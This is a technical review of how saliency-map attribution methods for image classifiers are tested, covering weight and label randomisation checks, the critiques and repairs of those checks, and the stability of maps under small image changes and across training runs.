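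A few pixels often have far larger attributions than the rest, and if they set the scale, the rest of the map is almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this. Many programs then rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The brightest pixel then has the same colour in every map, however large or small its attribution was, so comparing two maps doesn't show which image had the larger attributions.

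## Tests that randomise the model's weights or training labels

People often choose the saliency method and settings whose maps look best, but an edge detector's pictures can look just as convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement. A classifier's weights hold whatever it learned from its training data, so a map that explains the trained classifier should change when random numbers replace those weights. It should also change when the classifier is trained on randomly assigned labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

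### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, then those of each layer below in turn, down to the layer nearest the image. After each step, they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. This shows which layers a map depends on. The new weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

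The label test compared the maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Those labels had nothing to do with the images, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

The weight tests mainly used Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The team randomised its weights in 17 blocks. They also tested two small networks, one with convolutions and one without, each on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). The label test used only these two small networks.

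They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- The same correlation after taking absolute values, so that strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it count as the same.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps by their means, variances and covariance.
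- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

To calibrate these measures, the team compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a high value indicates real similarity. But it also means a method can get an excellent result in these tests by producing noise, a weakness that later critics examined.

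### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected when the network was trained on shuffled labels. But whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the measure used. In the cascading test on Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation, which failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have large areas of zeros, which score as similar under SSIM.

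Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For example, in Inception v4, a related network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map looked almost identical whether the network was trained or had completely random weights. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, so a person looking at one would have no reason to suspect that the network had been trained on random labels.

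Adebayo and colleagues originally overstated this failure, reporting that guided backpropagation maps did not change however many layers they randomised. They withdrew that claim in a correction published with their code. The maps are insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers does distort them. Even then, the map from a completely random network looks very similar to the input image. The team says that it updated the paper and that the overall findings are unchanged, but copies with the stronger wording still circulate.

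The early results for Guided Grad-CAM are also in some doubt. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the submitted Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, so it should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, but the submitted maps had visible detail in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero.

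Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the test on Inception v3, which used a photograph of a junco (a small bird), the bird's shape stayed visible in both maps after several blocks had been randomised. The maps also remained similar to the originals by SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps were still bright in much the same places as the originals, but differed in which pixels they marked as counting for the class and which against it.

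### Why integrated gradients keeps the shape of the image

A linear model shows how this happens. If f(x) = w·x, the slopes are the same everywhere, so integrated gradients gives each pixel (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ. (Adebayo and colleagues include an extra factor of ½, which is a mistake because the attributions would then add up to only half of the change in output.) If the weights are random, the gradient map is random noise, and the integrated gradients map is that noise multiplied by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, the integrated gradients map is zero wherever the image is black and strongest where the image is bright, so the map of a handwritten 3 is noise in the shape of a 3.

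This multiplication also distorts the similarity measures, as Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, pointed out in *A Note about*. They were replying to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). That paper had reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. On MNIST, the correlation for integrated gradients was nearly 1.

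Sundararajan and Taly traced the high correlation to black pixels. These make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, and their attributions are zero whatever the network's weights are. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. If two lists have zeros in the same half of their positions and unrelated positive numbers in the rest, their rank correlation is above 0.8. If the zeros are in the same 80% of positions, it is about 0.98.

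The two researchers therefore repeated the test on 50 digits, using only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation dropped sharply when they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They found almost the same value, 0.424, by multiplying the images by pairs of unrelated random vectors, so the remaining similarity came from the images, not the networks. When they included the black pixels again but kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0.

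They also found that the sum of the attributions approached zero as they randomised more layers. Completeness requires this, because the score for the original label fell too, but the usual rescaling of each map hides this decrease.

Adebayo and colleagues reported signed correlations in their full paper, so the two sides agree on the numbers. They still disagree about what a person sees in the maps. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that the display of attributions needs more work. They also say that their reply doesn't show integrated gradients to be trustworthy, only that the test had not shown it to be untrustworthy. The reply is convincing about the numbers that integrated gradients produces. It is less reassuring about the usual picture, because many people take absolute values when they display maps of photographs, which hides the changes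 in sign.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. They computed integrated gradients with and without this factor while randomising an Inception network from the top. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the maps with the factor. In the label test on MNIST, too, the digit stayed visible only in the maps with the factor.

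The result was different for BERT, a language model the team had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attributions from both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as the team randomised the top layer. BERT represents each word (or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum over that list. Positive and negative terms in the sum cancel, which removes most of the multiplier's effect. The same formula can therefore appear to fail the test on photographs and pass it on text.

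Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much structure it adds. Dropping it altogether sacrifices completeness, however.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input by making the classes compete for each pixel. Its maps change much more when the weights are randomised, and they lose the outline of the digit when the network has been trained on shuffled labels. The method does pass the checks, but removing the image's outline from a map removes the cause of failure without guaranteeing that the remaining values describe the classifier any better.

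### Why maps resemble the output of edge detectors

Multiplying by the image can't explain why plain gradients sometimes look like edges too. Adebayo and colleagues explained this with a very small network. It applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights w to a grey image x, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up what is left:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's response at position (i, j). Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if this response is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. The slope for a pixel away from the border is then

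∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ × wₖₘ

where k and m run from −1 to 1. The weights are the same everywhere in the image, so the slope depends only on which of the nine filter positions around the pixel have a non-negative response. In an even area, such as a clear sky, all nine usually behave alike, and so do those around the neighbouring pixels. The slope is therefore constant across the area. At an edge, some responses become negative and others don't, so the slope changes.

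A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the filter adds a pixel to its right-hand neighbour and subtracts its left-hand neighbour, and the row contains a drop from bright to dark:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 5 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The slope is 1 on both the bright and dark sides, and differs only around the edge. This filter's weights are arbitrary and were not trained to find edges, and most other weights would also produce a visible change somewhere along an edge.

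The map may still be accurate. One of the conference reviewers objected that a one-layer convolutional network is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map full of edges may be a fair account of it. The slopes in the table are the true slopes of this network. Adebayo and colleagues' derivation shows that a map can outline objects even when the network is untrained, so an outline isn't evidence of what a network has learned. But the derivation doesn't show that a map with edges is unfaithful. It also covers only one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar might happen in deeper networks.

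### Why some methods ignore the later layers

The more specific cause of guided backpropagation's failure is that it approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user asks about. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one convolutional layer of sufficiently many random filters, followed by a layer that computes the class scores.

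For each small patch of the image, guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that respond to the patch and have a positive connection to the class score. The filters are random, but those that respond to the patch all have weights that resemble it at least slightly. When the method adds up the filters it kept, their differences cancel and the resemblance remains, which leaves a copy of the patch. Together, these copies form a copy of the image.

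An ordinary gradient also includes the filters with negative connections to the class score. These filters contribute negative copies of the patch, which cancel the positive ones, so the gradient map of a random network is noise. This noise is the better result under the randomisation test.

Nie and colleagues calculated that around a thousand filters are enough to keep the error small when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Small filters therefore help make the pictures sharp. They extended the argument to deeper random networks and found that max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, makes deconvolution behave like guided backpropagation. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. But in the trained network VGG-16, the guided backpropagation maps of a tabby cat were also almost the same for every class they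 tried.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the problem in many more methods that alter the backward pass, including several versions of LRP. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images each, and found that the maps from most of these methods hardly depended on the later layers. For one version of LRP, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

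This version of LRP passes on only positive contributions. Each layer then acts on the relevance as a matrix, a table of multipliers, without any negative entries. Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. The map for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and the map for "dog" with all of it on the right:

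| Layers passed | "Cat" (left, right) | "Dog" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

Every layer mixes the relevance a little more, and after five layers the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices always approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in overall size or sign. Rescaling the map for display then removes the difference in size, so the last layer, which decides between cat and dog, has almost no influence on the picture.

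Negative relevance can prevent this insensitivity to later layers. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, was the only modified method in the study that passed. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, its maps also became insensitive to later layers, as their theory predicted. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem, because in ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input. The αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative contributions differently, was still insensitive at its most common setting (α = 2, β = 1). Much larger values solved the problem but made the maps noisy.

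*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises these theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. It argues that the modified methods show which information from the input the network uses, and that users are mistaken to read the values as scores of each pixel's importance. If this is right, a guided backpropagation map might still show which details of an image get through to the network, but it would still not explain why the answer was "cat" and not "dog".

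### Tasks on which an unchanged map may be correct

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because it was correct for both the trained and the random network. In an MNIST image, everything except the digit is black, so a trained network should rely on the digit and a random network can respond only to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original tests confused the effect of the method with the effect of the task. ImageNet may have the same problem, since its photographs often show one centred object.

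They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the network learns, but it also determines which images the researcher uses for the test. To separate the two effects, the researcher should consider every task t from which an image x could have come:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

In this formula, S(x; Mₜ) is the map from a model trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from a random model. The original test used only the ordinary task of naming the digit or object. If the two maps differ when the model is trained on another plausible task, the method depends on the model.

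Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For whole digits, the guided backpropagation maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another learned to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Maps from the first network highlighted the shape, and maps from the second highlighted the digit.
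- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and never from the group that included baboon. After training to about 77% accuracy, the network's maps highlighted only the espresso. A random network's maps highlighted both photographs, and so did those of a network with ordinary ImageNet training.

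Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well on all three. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test, done carefully, gives no reason to prefer either, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

These results rest on a handful of example images that the researchers judged by eye, but they refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They are compatible with the correction by Adebayo and colleagues and with the theory, because training on a new task can change the lower layers, and guided backpropagation is sensitive to those. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps for different classes in the same network and found that they hardly change. A developer could therefore use guided backpropagation to notice that a network has learned to ignore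 baboons, but not to explain why that network predicted "espresso" over "banana".

### Noise, skip connections and strong activations

Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in the cascading test, yet they clearly outperform plain gradients when researchers cover the highlighted regions and measure how much the classifier's confidence drops. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped to invent LRP, start from this contradiction and give several reasons why a good method might do badly in the cascading test.

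One reason is that the test rewards noise. SSIM multiplies several terms for each patch, and one of them is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in that patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole term is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. An extreme example would be a program that uses the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, and prints static. Its maps would change completely with every change of weights, so it would pass the test perfectly without explaining anything.

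Gradient maps are noisy, so a low similarity score may reflect noise in the map rather than how well it describes the trained network.

Another reason is that randomising a layer may hardly change the network's output. In a ResNet, skip connections carry each block's input around its layers and add it to the block's output. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little too. They also split the LRP map into the part that passed through the skip connection and the part that passed through the weights. The skip part was practically unchanged and dominated the total.

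Even without skip connections, cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so the lake should stay dark in every map. Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights above them are randomised. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, and the activations in one group are ten times those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. This probability rises with the size of the weak group, reaching 25% if it has 100 times as many neurons as the strong group.

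The parts of an image that most strongly activate the lower layers, such as a face or the outline of a fish, are therefore likely to dominate a map even when all the layers above are random. This means a faithful method's maps can't change completely. Only a less faithful method, such as a noisier one, could produce a lower similarity between the maps for the original and randomised models.

These arguments are a good defence of methods whose maps change only partly under randomisation. They don't apply to a method that gives the same map for "cat" and "dog" in a trained network, where the weights are intact and the two scores depend on different things. Sixt and colleagues' case against positive-only rules therefore still holds. Binder and colleagues also accept the original principle that a change in the model's behaviour should change the explanation. They object to using the amount of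 change to rank methods, and would use the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has any effect.

### Repairs and recent use

To address these objections, Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the features to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both changes would have to be adapted to each type of network, so the test would lose its main advantage, which is that it works the same way for all of them. They also suggest randomising from the bottom layer upwards, which removes the strongly activated features at the start.

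Hedström and colleagues proposed two more repairs in 2024. The first, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes it, averages the results over several noisy copies of each image. This should cancel much of the static in gradient maps that gives noisy methods an unfair advantage. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex, or disordered, the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps directly. A map that was already mostly noise can't become much more disordered, so it no longer scores well, and a guided backpropagation map that stays crisp still scores badly. Neither repair deals with Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because an unchanged map of a lone digit may still be correct.

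Recent papers mostly use simpler versions of the test, and these differ enough that their numbers are hard to compare. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a vision transformer and reports low absolute rank correlations, but somewhat higher values on another measure of correlation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) evaluates a method for explaining why a network represents two inputs as similar. The results depended heavily on the order of randomisation. When layers were randomised from the top down, the rank correlation between old and new maps never exceeded 0.28, but shuffling the weights of one layer alone left it at 0.92. The paper treats a complete change of the map as the desirable outcome, but by Binder and colleagues' reasoning, 0.92 could just as well mean that this layer matters little to the network.

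*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and calculates one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. Larger values count as evidence that a map depends on what the network has learned. However, noise still raises this score, and because the score ignores the sign of the correlation, a map whose attributions all switched sign would count as unchanged.

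*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. It randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 and still describes the setting with the lowest similarity as performing "best" (the quotation marks are in the paper).

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by randomising every layer at once. It introduces SEAMS, which marks the pixels sufficient for a classifier's output, and its authors were concerned that the masks resembled the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks from the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4% of their combined area. The random network has no trained layers, so surviving strong activations can't explain the remaining correlation. The small overlap is good evidence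 that the masks aren't simply traced edges, but it is no evidence that they mark the right pixels, because randomly placed masks would also overlap very little.

### What a failure or a pass justifies

Failing one of these tests is a reason to reject a method for tasks that depend on whatever its maps don't reflect. If the maps don't change when the upper layers are randomised, they are unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another or for finding faults in those layers. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a method may still suit tasks that require only knowledge of the network's architecture, since untrained convolutional networks already extract useful features from images.

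Before rejecting a method, a tester should check that the randomisation really changed the class scores, because it may not have in a network with skip connections. The comparison should keep the signs of the attributions and leave out pixels that are zero by construction. It should also include some images for which a trained and an untrained network ought to give different maps, like the espresso and the baboon. Guided backpropagation passes that last check even though its maps barely change with the class, so it is also useful to compare the trained network's maps for two different classes, which requires no randomisation.

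Passing the tests justifies a much weaker conclusion than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. The plain gradient, for instance, passes but misses features whose effect has saturated. Passing by a wider margin also doesn't necessarily mean a method is better. A method with a similarity of 0.1 may be more faithful than one with 0.3, or only noisier, and telling which requires a different kind of experiment.

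## How much maps change with the image or the training run

In a randomisation test, a good map changes because the model has changed. In a stability test, the map arguably should stay much the same. The tester either alters a photograph too slightly for a person or the classifier to respond, or trains the same network again from a different random start. The map often changes anyway, and it is hard to tell whether the method or the model is the cause.

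### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured how tiny changes to an image altered the 1,000 most important pixels in its saliency map. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. They first brightened or darkened every pixel by a random amount, up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed the same, whether the map came from gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share only about 2%, so the maps were still related, and they kept their overall shape.

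Changes to the image chosen to disturb the map altered it much more than other changes of the same size. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but in a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted area shifted from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*) showed that the new map could be almost anything. They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. The map of a dog photograph could be made to closely match that of a cat photograph while the network's outputs changed by only about a thousandth. In one example, the map contained a legible sentence saying it had been manipulated. These results matter most when someone has a motive to mislead. Random noise changes maps less, but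 it affects everyone because cameras and image compression add noise too.

### Why the map can move when the score doesn't

The classifier that scores "dog" by the stronger of two pieces of evidence, f = max(face, tail), is enough to produce this effect. Suppose one photograph has the values (2.51, 2.49) and a nearly identical one has (2.49, 2.51). The output is 2.51 for both. With baseline (0, 0), the attributions are:

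| Method | First image (face, tail) | Second image (face, tail) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.51, 0 | 0, 2.51 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| Shapley values | 1.265, 1.245 | 1.245, 1.265 |

The gradient is correct both times, because a tiny increase in the face raises the first output and not the second. Ghorbani and colleagues defend saliency maps on these grounds, arguing that the map accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each image and that the fragility is in the network. But either feature alone would give almost the full output in both images, so anyone who takes the integrated gradients map to show what the answer depends on will reach opposite conclusions about two images that the model treats alike. Shapley values avoid this here because they also count what each feature would add without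 the other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant nearby. This requirement is reasonable if the map is meant to explain how the model treats similar images, but wrong if it is meant to show which small change would alter the score of one exact image.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. In the example, the points with output 2.51 form a line with a right-angled corner at (2.51, 2.51). The gradient is always perpendicular to a line of equal output, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. A ReLU network can have a corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. For networks that use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, the team proved that

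‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby images with the same score, and h is the gradient rescaled to length 1. The distance d is the length of the shortest path between the images that keeps the score constant, and λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. The theorem assumes the gradient never gets too close to zero there. It gives only an upper limit, so strong curvature allows a large change in the map but doesn't guarantee one.

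Maps of large images are more fragile because many tiny changes to the input can add up. In a simple model with d equal weights and a weight vector of fixed length, changing every input by the same small amount in the worst direction has an effect proportional to √d. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 by 32, so the effect is seven times as large. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found maps of small images more robust than maps of ImageNet photographs.

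### The same picture in a different encoding

A change in a map is misleading if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) constructed such a case in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by adding a constant to the images and adjusting the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. The adjusted network gives the same output for each shifted image as the original network gives for the unshifted one.

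Gradient times input can change with how pixel values are encoded, even when the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose a network with one pixel computes the score 2x, where x is 0 for black and 1 for white. If black is instead encoded as −1 and white as 0, the score 2x + 2 gives the same outputs as before. The gradient is 2 in both versions, but gradient times input changes from 2 to 0 for a white pixel and from 0 to −2 for a black one. For a white handwritten digit on a black background, the attributions would move from the digit to the background.

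Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, while gradient times input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation changed. Integrated gradients maps changed if the baseline was always 0, but not if it was always black. When the team added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline.

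This second failure happens because the baseline stays a single colour. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline too leaves the difference between image and baseline unchanged, along with the slopes along the path, so the map can't change. Integrated gradients therefore needs a baseline that keeps its meaning when the encoding changes. Averaging over noise doesn't remove that need, since SmoothGrad had the same problem as whichever method it was applied to.

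### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a common measure of stability under small changes to the image. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map that any alteration up to size r can cause:

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(f, x) is the map for model f and image x. In practice, software tries a few random alterations of the image and keeps the largest difference between the resulting maps and Φ(f, x). Lower values mean a more stable map, but a few random alterations can miss the worst case. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, for instance, tried only five per image.

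Max-sensitivity does not measure whether a map has anything to do with the model. A program that prints the same grey rectangle for every image scores exactly 0, the best possible score, because Φ(f, y) and Φ(f, x) are always equal. Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed max-sensitivity for integrated gradients without the input multiplier, averaged over ten images. It was 0.26 for a trained Inception network and only slightly worse, at 0.30, after they randomised all the network's layers, which erased what it had learned.

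Yeh and colleagues point out the problem with constant maps and accept that a map may be sensitive because the model is. They therefore pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the score responds to larger changes in the image. A constant map usually can't do well on both.

### Networks from different training runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained many copies of a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. They compared gradient maps from single networks with the mean map over 50 networks. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted in a single network's map barely overlapped the area highlighted in the mean map.

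They chose those examples by hand to show large differences, so their averages over many images are better evidence. To compute these averages, they trained 30 networks of each type. The 30 ResNet-18 networks had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the overall size of the mean map by the overall size of the standard deviation across networks. When the SNR is below 1, the differences between the networks' maps are larger than what the maps have in common.

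| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

If the runs are independent, the typical similarity between two networks' maps is about SNR²/(1 + SNR²), where identical maps score 1. This gives 0.26 for the ResNet-18 gradient and 0.85 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's higher score may be partly an artefact, because its maps have no negative values and so even unrelated ones are somewhat similar.

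The measured similarity between two networks' maps depends heavily on the measure used. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks, each on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity of the two networks' maps was 0.87 for Grad-CAM and 0.16 for gradients. For the 500 brightest pixels in each map, the shared area was 11% of the combined area for Grad-CAM and 6% for gradients. Grad-CAM's smooth blobs raise its structural similarity. Its pixel overlap is sensitive to small shifts of the peak, which can remove all the overlap because 500 pixels fill less than half of one cell in Grad-CAM's 7-by-7 grid.

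Random starting weights cause only part of the variation between training runs. Woerl and colleagues found that the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83 when every network started from the same weights, so the order of the training images matters too. In experiments on pictures of clothes, wider networks gave more consistent maps, while deeper networks and those with ReLUs or max-pooling gave less consistent maps.

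The maps may still be right despite this variation. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of a dog, and each map may correctly show what its own network uses. The variation is a serious problem, however, for researchers who use a classifier to learn about the world, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth, because a map from one network may reflect that training run more than it reflects tumours.

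Recent work suggests that how much maps change between training runs depends largely on which parts of the network are retrained. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small final part, ten times for each architecture. The maps were mostly stable across the ten versions, particularly for two of the architectures. Maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted people's ratings about equally well. The ten versions shared most of their weights, so their agreement doesn't contradict the results of Woerl and colleagues, who retrained the whole network.

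The way a vision transformer is trained can invert its maps. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied maps made by applying the final classification layer to each patch separately, as if the patch were the class token. In a standard ViT-B/16, the object's patches had a higher average score than the background in 98.4% of images. When the same architecture was trained with a different optimisation method, this happened in only 6.4%. Both versions classified images accurately.

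Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a toy transformer can implement the best possible classification rule with infinitely many settings of its weights, some of which highlight the object and others the background. Unlike two networks that rely on different parts of a dog, these settings all give the same output for every input. The inversion can therefore only reflect how the network stores information internally, not a difference in what the answer depends on.

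Individual maps can vary even when summaries over a dataset remain stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how models distribute attribution over regions of the image and finds that the correlations between models change little across training runs.

### Remedies and what they cost

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, usually makes the map more stable. For gradient maps multiplied by the input, Yeh and colleagues found that it reduced max-sensitivity on ImageNet from 1.16 to 0.59, and infidelity very slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. Ye and Farnia, however, report that adding more noise makes maps from models trained on different training sets more alike but less faithful.

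The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Ye and Farnia define fidelity as closeness to the original, unsmoothed map, so averaging necessarily reduces it. Infidelity measures how poorly a map predicts the effect of larger changes to the image, and a smoothed map can predict that effect better than the slope at a single point can. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that the real tension is between fidelity at one image and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. Smoothing makes maps from different training runs only modestly more similar. With noise at 15% of the pixel range, the structural similarity of the two ResNet-50 gradient maps rose from 0.16 to 0.23.

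Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead, replacing each ReLU with softplus when they compute the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus with a small β rounds off the corner in the ReLU. If a neuron's input moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the slope of a ReLU drops from 1 to 0, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 drops only from 0.52 to 0.48. Lowering β largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. It needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs dozens, but as with SmoothGrad, the map describes a smoother network than the one making the predictions.

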